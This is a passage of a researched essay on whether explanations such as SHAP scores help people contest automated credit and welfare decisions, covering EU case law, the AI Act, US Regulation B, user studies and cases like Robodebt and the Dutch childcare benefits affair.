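The idea rests on the principle of total evidence, which they trace to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Under this principle, people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available to them. In support, they offer a theorem that an ideal model will, on average, make no more wrong decisions than an ideal model that uses only some of the same features.

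As stated, the theorem counts every wrong decision equally, so it can fail for a cautious lender. Suppose 200 applicants look alike on file and each has an 82 percent chance of repaying. A bank with an 80 percent cutoff approves them all, and 36 default. Extra evidence then divides them into 100 people with a 90 percent chance and 100 with a 74 percent chance. The bank approves the first group, of whom 10 default, and refuses the second, of whom 74 would have repaid. The extra evidence has raised the number of wrong decisions from 36 to 84.

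But a cutoff of 0.80 makes sense only if the bank considers a bad loan four times as serious as a wrong refusal. With that weighting, the total falls from 144 (36 × 4) to 114 (10 × 4 + 74), so the principle holds if we count errors as the bank does. More evidence can also be bad for applicants, since 100 people lost loans they would have got if the bank had known less.

In practice, the bank has no model that includes the contract, so nobody can look up the 88 percent. The applicant has to argue that the contract makes enough of a difference, and the two sides negotiate. Bank staff sometimes do this already. The German research institute HIIG interviewed an adviser who had assumed that his bank could not offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to have the application processed manually. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to submit evidence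 like the contract routinely, especially when the model predicts poorly or is very uncertain about the person. Even then, some wrong refusals will stand. An applicant who is going to win the lottery would repay her loan, but she has no evidence of that today.

### Costs, secrets and conflicting aims

All of this would cost money, because a bank would have to train many models, each meeting its standards of fairness and accountability, and pay staff to read what applicants submit. Queries and full access to data might also expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that a right to contest decisions is empty without this evidence, and that an institution unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

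The three kinds differ a good deal in how much work they take. Showing an applicant her own file takes little, and it reveals which facts the model uses but not how it combines them. Producing the set of models takes a lot, but since the set must not depend on any one applicant's features, the bank can train it once and use it for everybody. Only the work of reading extra evidence grows with every complaint.

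A deeper difficulty is that the argument relies on aims the bank and the applicant share, such as lending to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, and they leave open who should then provide the evidence and who should mediate. A bank that wanted few complaints could define its procedure so narrowly that its models differed only in their random starting points. Their predictions would probably differ less than if the bank had also varied the type of model. An outside examiner would have to decide which choices to vary.

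They also deliberately leave aside ethical objections to the rule, which other researchers have studied at length. This is a large omission for some applicants. If past discrimination has made people in one district poorer and more likely to default, 100 accurate models may all refuse a resident whose file is correct and who has nothing to add to it. None of the three kinds of evidence helps her, so she would have to contest the rule itself.

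### Arguing from written norms

To contest a rule, people need a standard to judge it by. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) notes that in legal theory, justifying a decision often means showing that it meets established standards. A bank that refused an applicant because of her low income and recent defaults would have to cite a norm that makes those facts good grounds for refusal.

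Henin and Daniel Le Métayer set out this idea in *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021) and built an interactive tool around it, called Algocate, which uses norms to generate evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because someone must first state all the norms in formal logic and rank the strength of the arguments.

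Similar requirements appear in computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents arguments and the conflicts between them formally. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) models an appeal as a turn-by-turn dialogue between the affected person and the institution's representative. In its loan example, the representative argues that an applicant cannot have a youth loan because she is over 18. She replies that she is unemployed and under 25, which defeats the first argument if the lender's policy makes an exception for such people. The representative can then dispute her age by producing an identity card that shows she is 26. Arguments that rest on recorded facts are the strongest, but she can still show that the record is wrong. The appeal succeeds or fails when one side has no strong enough argument left.

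For this to work, the two sides must start with a policy to judge the decision against, a shared formal language, a list of the arguments and evidence that count, and a way to settle which argument beats another. A mortgage lender might write down that debts above 40 percent of income count against an applicant, that a signed employment contract is evidence of income, and that a new contract outranks last year's payslips. A learned model contains no such statements, so the lender's staff would have to write them. Christodoulos Ioannou and Loizos Michael built a prototype arbitrator for these dialogues in 2024, but Dignum and colleagues say the approach still needs empirical validation.

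The dialogue can reach the rule as well as the decision. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, imagine a lender with three rules:

- Someone who is employed and has had no career breaks has continuous employment.
- Someone with continuous employment gets a loan.
- Someone without it does not.

A feature-importance score would show a mother who was refused a loan that her career breaks counted against her. She can see why from the lender's rules, which define parental leave as a gap in continuous employment. She can challenge that definition as biased, and if she succeeds, the lender can add an exception that applies to all applicants. Leofante and colleagues argue that contesting a system therefore takes more than an explanation. The person needs grounds for her objection and a way to put it to the system, and the system has to be able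 to change in response.

Some formal methods use numbers instead of fixed rankings. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025), for example, examines how to change the weights on the links between arguments in a graph so that a particular argument reaches a desired strength. The bank and the applicant would still have to agree on what justifies changing a weight, because otherwise she could choose the weights that got her the loan.

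Written norms can also exclude evidence that should overrule a decision. A bank can list only the arguments it foresees, and the facts a model leaves out are often ones that nobody foresaw. Dignum and colleagues allow people to contest the list itself, but a person or body with authority over the bank would have to hear that dispute.

In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) score whole systems from 0 to 1, based on an institution's answers to a questionnaire about eight properties. Explainability has a weight of 0.30. Openness to challenges, traceability and safeguards against retaliation have weights of 0.12 each, adaptivity and auditing 0.10 each, and ease of contesting and the quality of explanations 0.07 each.

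Moreira and colleagues' main example is a hospital system that reads chest X-rays. Patients have no formal way to appeal, and only clinicians can challenge a result, yet the system scores 0.551. The changes they consider highly feasible would raise this to 0.622, and a set of harder changes would raise it to 0.927. They acknowledge that the scores depend on subjective judgments. The weights are also questionable. Replacing the system with a model people can understand would add 0.15, while letting patients challenge results and making challenges as easy as the scale allows would add less than 0.12.

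## What does the law entitle an affected person to know?

Evidence of a mistake is little use to Aisha if her bank can lawfully withhold it. If she had applied in a European Union country, two articles of the GDPR would matter most. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 15(1)(h) lets anyone subject to such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

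Under the three exceptions in Article 22, an institution may decide automatically if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her have a human intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on an authorising law, as a benefits agency might, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. A benefit claimant may therefore have to look for her right to contest in national legislation.

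Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. That phrase comes from recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself. Partly for this reason, Wachter and colleagues doubted in 2017 that the GDPR gave people much help. The Court of Justice of the EU has since settled part of the argument in two cases about credit scores.

### When a score counts as a decision

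SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The Court rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the bank would owe the applicant an explanation it could not give, while the agency that had the information would have no duty to share it. Freiesleben and colleagues write that the Court understood "decision" broadly.

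So a bank that buys its scores and nearly always follows them cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the letter. The ruling helps an applicant less if their score falls in a middle band that loan officers actually examine. The Court did not say how often staff must depart from a score before the lender stops drawing strongly on it.

### The €10 phone contract

The second case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved, and the company went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

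Dun & Bradstreet had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The information also seemed false, because it indicated that she had very good credit, whereas the assessment behind the refusal did not. The company disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

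CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

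The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". It reasoned that the main purpose of the information this article requires is to let people exercise their rights to express a view and contest the decision, which they could not do fully without understanding the reasons for it. Some language versions of the regulation call for useful or relevant information and others for significant information, and the court concluded that these meanings complement one another. The institution must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the system is.

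The Court held that an institution cannot comply just by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have satisfied the duty by itself. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might instead accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, but it did not require one. Such a statement is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

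The Court dealt separately with errors in the data. The general right of access in Article 15 lets a person check that her data are correct and entitles her to a copy. Aisha could use this right to see the debt-to-income ratio of 50 percent in her file, and another article gives her a right to have the ratio corrected if it is wrong. She has these rights whether software or a loan officer made the decision. The right of access also covers data that a company generates about a person, so she could ask for her score of 0.74.

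### What happens to trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

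This takes the final decision about secrecy away from the company. It also partly answers the worry that a bank will choose whichever explanation is hardest to attack, since an official who can see the protected material can compare it with what the bank told the applicant. But the applicant may never see the material herself. The Vienna judges had asked whether the information must let her contest the decision "in a real, profound and promising way", and whether she must be able to check that information. The Court required the company to explain what it had actually done, but did not give her the expert's list of other people's scores to check the explanation against. The procedure is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment on what that ruling required.

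### Would a list of SHAP scores be enough?

The judgment does not mention SHAP or any other explanation technique, so the answer has to come from the standard it sets. A bank could reasonably argue for sending Aisha her three scores, because they identify personal data the model used, fit on one line, and are easier to read than a formula. The Vienna court had also asked whether a person must be told how much each input influenced her rating, which is roughly what the scores measure.

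Her lawyer could reply that the scores do not describe the principles the bank applied, since lenders with very different rules can produce the same scores. An applicant with three identical scores would learn only that three facts had counted equally, which is close to the "equal weighting" that Dun & Bradstreet reported to CK. The Austrian court found a statement of that kind inadequate. She also could not work out from the scores how different data would have changed the result, which is the one form of explanation the Court of Justice suggested.

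The bank's best reply would rely on the judgment's wording. The English text says that a person must be able to understand which of her data the institution used. A list of scores is enough for that, but so is a list of features without scores. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the institution used that data. The press release is not binding, but it fits better with the requirement to explain the procedure and principles, and with the aim of letting people contest decisions.

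A bare list of feature-importance scores would therefore probably not meet the legal requirement, at least for a model that combines features in complicated ways. A bank that used a simple points system should have little trouble meeting it if it disclosed the points and the pass mark in plain language. A bank with a complex model could add the recorded values, the cutoff and a statement of which changes would have led to approval, but then the scores would hardly be needed.

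The phrase "actually applied" also creates a problem for a bank that uses a simpler model to explain a complex one. If the two models give different results for an applicant, the simpler model's rules did not produce her refusal. The Court requires a concise explanation, so some simplification must be lawful, but it did not say how inaccurate a simplified explanation may be.

### Does the right to contest require more?

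Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the common explanation methods cannot satisfy the GDPR on their own. In their view, these methods reveal at most an error about somebody similar, so an institution that provides nothing else should not count as having made an adequate effort to comply. They find a legal basis for each kind of evidence they recommend, but say only that people "arguably" have a right to it.

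| What the applicant wants | Legal basis | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded facts about her | The right of access, and the duty in recital 71 to correct inaccurate data | Little, unless the file contains secrets or other people's data |
| To try other inputs in the model | A broad reading of the right to an explanation | The Court suggested telling people the effect of different data, not letting them choose the questions |
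| To submit facts the model left out | The right to express her point of view | The GDPR does not say how much weight the institution must give them |
| To know how equally good models would have decided | The duty in recital 71 to minimise the risk of errors | The bank did not apply those other models to her |

The right to see the recorded facts has by far the strongest support, and the right to be told about other models has the weakest. The Court referred to the principles actually applied, and it is hard to read that phrase as covering a model the bank never used. A recital about minimising errors may require the bank to test its model for this kind of disagreement, but not to report the result to each applicant.

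Some evidence also supports the opposite view, that an explanation method can be enough. Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactuals partly with the GDPR in mind, and the Court has said that a national court could find such information "sufficiently transparent and intelligible". If one did, a bank could comply with Article 15(1)(h) by telling Aisha that it would have lent to her at a ratio below 35 percent.

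The two views concern different duties, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Court was interpreting the right to information. Article 22 separately requires the bank to let her contest the decision, and a bank that had explained itself well would still break the law if it then ignored her payslips. But the GDPR does not specify what a reviewer must examine or when a challenge should succeed. Freiesleben and colleagues quote the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who call the right to contest "barely articulated" in the regulation. Freiesleben and colleagues fill this gap with an argument about what would make the right worth having, but none of the judgments described here has yet required a court to adopt it.

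### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains a second right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask an institution that used a high-risk AI system in a decision about her to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

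The most important difference from the GDPR is that Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated. If a loan officer considered Aisha's score and then refused her, she would probably fall outside Article 22 but could still rely on Article 86. The request also goes to the institution that used the system, so she would ask her bank rather than an agency she had never dealt with.

Article 86 is narrower in other ways. It covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those that help run critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, and others used in employment, education and migration. Software that only follows rules written by people generally does not count as AI under the Act, but the GDPR covers it. Article 86 also applies only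 where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person protected by the GDPR would normally rely on the GDPR instead. Article 86 does not include a right to contest a decision, so an applicant who learned from the bank's explanation that the loan officer had misread her score would need another law to make the bank reconsider.

"Main elements" could mean the facts that counted most or the reasons why they counted. A bank would probably prefer the first meaning, which a short list of features might satisfy. Kolářová and Schmude's argument for justifications would support the second. The Act's preamble favours a demanding reading, because it adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

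It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment that, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, moved the date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services to 2 December 2027. But the amendment postponed only certain obligations and categories of system and left the general date unchanged, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main obligations on high-risk systems, so an applicant could argue that it has applied since August. Her bank would reply that its system does not count as high-risk until the rules on classification take effect. It seems safer for an applicant refused in December 2026 not to count on Article 86.

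### Proposals to amend the GDPR

The European Commission has also proposed changes to Article 22 itself, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected to two of them. One would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with permission to make them under certain conditions. The other would let an institution treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi feared that automated decisions would become the default in credit and employment and that human intervention would become a formality.

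The Council, which represents the member states, has gone back and forth on changing Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the first compromise draft had dropped the changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, kept the article worded as a right but again explained that an institution may decide automatically even if a human could make the decision. It also kept the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. Such a change would make it easier for a bank to defend its use of automation, but a refused applicant could still challenge the result.

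Changes to the right of access could matter more to Aisha, who wants a mortgage. The Commission wanted to let institutions refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data, and a bank might have accused her of this. The Council's May draft instead required the institution to show an abusive intention, but one of its examples was a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". Requesting one's file to prepare an honest lawsuit should not fit that description, though a bank that expected to be sued would have a reason to argue that it did.

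None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. The two must then negotiate. Until they agree, Article 22 and the right of access remain as the Court interpreted them.

### Reason codes in American credit law

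American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender may not give as its only reason that she fell short of the required score.

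Lenders that use scores usually choose from a list of standard phrases, each with a code, such as "excessive obligations in relation to income". The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to select them. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 150 points:

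| Factor | Aisha's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 20 | 55 | 30 |
| Years in her job | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| Credit history | 60 | 45 | 62 |
| Total | 125 | 150 | 152 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, she loses 35 points on her debts and 5 on her job, so her debts are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she loses 10 points on her debts and 15 on her job, so the main reason is her short time in the job. Both answers are acceptable under the commentary, which also permits other methods that give substantially similar results.

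In a points system like this, where the lender adds up the points, these gaps are SHAP scores with the sign reversed, and the comparison group is the baseline. American law therefore accepts something very like a short list of feature-importance scores, and it lets the lender choose the baseline. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also requires the lender to name a factor that counted, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain why the factor should count.

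Complex models make it harder to tell which reasons are accurate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed this in two circulars. In May 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that lenders must be able to validate any after-the-fact explanation methods they use, which may be impossible for some models. In September 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the closest phrase from the sample list if that phrase does not reflect the real reason. The Bureau can change the interpretation in these circulars, but the duty to give specific principal reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

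An American applicant has no general right to make the lender reconsider. She can sue for discrimination, and if the lender relied on a credit agency's report, she can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes in it. But she can't use this dispute process to correct the lender's own file. If a clerk at the bank had typed 50 instead of 30, the report would not show the error, and Aisha would learn only that her obligations were excessive in relation to her income.

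## Have explanations helped people contest decisions in practice?

Researchers have run many experiments on explanations, but hardly any test whether people who receive an explanation are better at spotting mistaken decisions than people who don't. Most ask people how fair a decision seems. Court cases and official inquiries provide more evidence about contesting decisions, although the people who won them rarely relied on an explanation from the institution.

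### How fair a refusal seems

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four styles of explanation. Participants read about fictional people a computer had decided against, such as Sarah, a driver who did not qualify for the cheapest insurance. The first style marked each factor with plus or minus signs, much like a list of feature-importance scores. The second stated which changes would have got Sarah the cheapest rate. The third described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave the share of people of her age, sex and driving record who had qualified. Participants then rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and whether Sarah deserved the result.

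In the larger experiment, 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, and the style generally made no significant difference. Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person. They tended to rate the similar-customer explanation lowest, especially compared with the one that listed changes. Where style had a significant effect in this group, it accounted for only about 4 to 8 percent of the variation in ratings, judging by the published test statistics. These tests compared the styles with one another, so they do not show whether any explanation is better than none.

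The study measured only perceived justice. The researchers invented the explanations, and nobody could appeal. In a separate lab study, 19 people thought aloud while reading. One of them saw that a loan applicant had scored minus 7 for existing debts, and felt that debts were relevant but the number was out of proportion. This could have been the start of an objection to the rule, but the reader had no standard for judging whether 7 was too much.

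Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) added the possibility of an appeal in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They told 267 people that a bank had refused Kim a loan for a house or a holiday. Some participants saw the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval, while others saw only what information the bank had requested. Some learned that Kim could appeal, and some learned that an employee checked any case where the system's confidence was low.

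The explanation had a large effect on whether people thought the bank had informed Kim properly (partial η² = 0.22, meaning it explained 22 percent of the variation not explained by the other factors). The right to appeal had a somewhat smaller effect on whether the procedure seemed fair (0.14), and the employee's checks had no detectable effect. Even with an appeal, participants on average disagreed that Kim had a say in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average ratings were −0.81 and −0.65 for the two kinds of appeal and −1.84 without an appeal.

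The researchers found no sign that the right to appeal seemed more valuable to participants when Kim also had an explanation, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of this effect by about 13 to 1. The effect should have appeared if people valued explanations mainly as a means of contesting decisions. This is surprising for anyone who defends explanations as a basis for appeals, but the participants spent less than eight minutes on somebody else's loan and never had to write an appeal themselves.

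### Liking an explanation and being able to use it

Laypeople do seem to like lists of factor weights. Before that experiment, the same researchers asked 58 people which explanations would best show someone what to use in challenging a decision. A combination of weights and counterfactuals got 29 percent of the votes, weights alone 21 percent and counterfactuals alone 17 percent. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, likewise found that people generally disliked counterfactuals, though they disliked them less after a refusal.

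People can be wrong about which explanations help them. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) tested understanding by having participants predict a detector's verdicts on various texts, before and after seeing explanations of its verdicts. Participants' predictions were 13.12 percent worse after they saw LIME explanations and slightly better after SHAP explanations, though the SHAP improvement was not statistically significant. Participants still rated LIME the most useful of the three methods, so researchers relying on a survey alone would have recommended the method that made predictions worse.

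A few studies have tested whether explanations help people recognise a wrong output, but their participants were making decisions with AI advice, as a loan officer might. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) found that feature-based explanations changed how fair people thought the advice was, and that this perception was related to how readily they followed it. The explanations did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Recent work often still studies decision-makers. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus information about its bias.

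These results do not transfer directly to Aisha, who could recognise a wrong figure about herself that a loan officer would miss. None of the experiments described here gave people a mix of right and wrong decisions about themselves and recorded which ones they appealed. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, complained that most studies treat explanations as ends in themselves and ignore the right to contest. A better experiment would put errors into some refusals and count appeals against both wrong and right decisions, because an explanation that only made everybody more likely to appeal would not have helped anyone find a mistake.

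### What people ask for when a city accuses them

Interviews give a better idea of what people would do with an explanation. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each received a fictional letter in which their own city accused them of renting illegally and warned of a fine of up to €21,750. They also got an information sheet about the AI system that had supposedly flagged them, which was based on one Amsterdam had planned. The sheet included a mock SHAP explanation, in which the street code added 3.87 to the risk, the field for an anonymous report 2.5 and the floor area 0.63.

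All 21 people first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the scores did not explain this. One asked whether the city was saying that they had broken the law or only that there was some probability they had, and demanded concrete reasoning instead of numbers. Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision to check whether they had complied with it. Such an explanation would be close to the rule-based kind that Vredenburgh recommends.

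What else participants wanted depended on their situation and knowledge. Someone with a valid permit could produce it. Some participants began to question the system itself only when they imagined that they had never rented out the property, because that is hard to prove. Those who knew little about AI were mostly not interested in how it worked, since they could not see how to use the information. People who had worked on fairness in AI were the ones who wanted to challenge the weights or the choice of features. Participants generally thought it would be more feasible to challenge the system as a group, and many wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge.

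Legal experts may also struggle with technical explanations. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed experts in law and AI SHAP and other explanations of a credit decision. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking information, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

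Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, asked 14 European experts how explanation and contestation fit together when public bodies use AI. The experts sorted 40 cards, which named ways to explain or contest decisions, into groups of their own choosing. They then discussed a fictional claimant flagged by the fraud-detection algorithm of CAF, the French family benefits agency.

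The researchers drew three distinctions from these interviews: between describing a system and justifying it, between contesting a decision individually and contesting a system collectively, and between going to court and using other channels, such as an ombudsman. The experts thought that descriptions alone could not show that a decision was legitimate, and that individual complaints were unlikely to change a system. They also saw little use in explaining a system to individuals if the system was meant to punish them or singled out vulnerable groups. One expert warned that an agency that handled contestation properly would be overwhelmed with complaints.

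The study records the opinions of experts, some of whom the researchers found through their own networks. It also isn't entirely independent of the other evidence, because Yurrita also worked on the loan experiment and the rental interviews, and Schmude contributed to the position paper in favor of justifications. Real disputes are a separate check on whether reasons and collective action matter as much as these studies suggest.

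### Robodebt

Many appeals fail before the quality of an explanation could matter. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a platform's moderation of their content. The platform often gave them no instructions for appealing or never replied.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a calculation simple enough to explain in a sentence. The welfare department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no further details, the department spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

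Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, or A$2,000 in each. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she has no income. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 to each, including those in which she earned nothing. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and people earning A$1,000 a fortnight are ineligible, the department will demand 13 × A$500 = A$6,500 from her, even though she owes nothing.

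Vredenburgh notes that knowing how these debts were calculated helped people correct them. But people also needed payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier. The department had previously often obtained such records from employers itself.

Some people won their individual cases without changing the rule. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings of this kind, so few people found out and the averaging continued. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid helped Madeleine Masterton challenge the method in the Federal Court. The department then reduced her debt to zero, which left her with nothing to dispute. Legal Aid brought another case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no proper legal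 basis.

A class action followed. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

Amato's lawyers succeeded by comparing the averaging rule with the law, under which benefits depend on income in each fortnight. They did not need source code or a ranking of features, and the formula had no hidden features to rank. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. That advice would have helped claimants, but even a perfect explanation of how the department calculated a debt would not have included it.

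### Secret scores in Houston

The Houston school district rated teachers partly on a score that a software company, SAS, calculated from their students' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. Like teachers rated by Washington's IMPACT model, Houston's teachers could not find out exactly how the scores worked, because SAS treated its software as a trade secret. Several teachers and their union sued in 2014.

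An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores with the limited access he had to the company's software. The district did not check the scores. It had also told teachers that it could not correct one person's score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everybody else's results.

In May 2017 a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but allowed a trial on whether the district had denied them due process by giving them no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body could not use a secret algorithm fairly, it should stop using it for such decisions. The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, and it paid US$237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

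Evidence that nobody outside the company could check the scores helped the teachers get this result, even though they had not proved that any particular score was wrong. They could not have checked a list of the factors behind a score either.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors in claiming childcare benefits. It often demanded a whole year's benefits back because of a small mistake, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. A self-learning model chose some of the claims for officials to check, using features that included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Fraud teams also targeted all the parents who used particular childcare agencies, so the model was not responsible for every case.

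Many parents knew the rule, because the authority told them that it required them to repay all the money. But they appealed and lost, because the highest administrative court, the Council of State, had upheld this reading of the law. In October 2019 the court changed its position and held that the authority could consider how serious the mistake was.

The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented parents from one agency whose payments had stopped at about the same time, so she could see a pattern that no family could have seen from its own letter. The National Ombudsman investigated that group and criticised the authority in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, together with two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then spent years obtaining documents. Some parents who asked for their own files received pages that officials had almost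 completely blacked out. A parliamentary committee condemned the authority's conduct in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

The Dutch data protection authority found in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. Information about features mattered most in this part of the affair. A full list of the model's inputs would have revealed the problem without any scores, although accurate scores might have helped show how much difference nationality made.

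Campaigners have since challenged the French fraud-detection system that Schmude's experts discussed, using the model's actual weights. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of older versions and showed that facts such as a low income raised a person's risk score. The model added up weighted factors, so the weights in the code were the rule for calculating the score, as in a lender's points system. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop CAF from using the algorithm.

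### A wider set of disputes

Famous scandals are a biased sample, because people mostly hear about challenges that succeeded. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. They include court cases, settlements and regulators' findings. He classified them by how well the institution had explained itself and by whether the challengers had obtained evidence about the system, such as its inputs, its outputs or comparable cases. This is how often they won in the cases that had finished:

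| Explanation from the institution | Challengers with evidence | Challengers without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

People who had evidence won just as often with no explanation as with a detailed one. The four who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

These figures need considerable caution. Stewart classified all the cases himself, his totals differ slightly between tables, and the last column has only 13 cases. In borderline cases, he counted challengers as having some evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so the category partly measures how strong their case already was. Lawyers also tend to turn down cases they cannot prove. Stewart accepts that this kind of selection almost certainly explains much of the difference, and does not claim that giving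 people evidence would make them win.

Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups had evidence in all 85 of their finished cases. People who relied on private lawyers and had no evidence won one case in eight. An explanation might still have helped some people realise that they had a case, but this cannot be determined from Stewart's data, which leaves out people who never complained.

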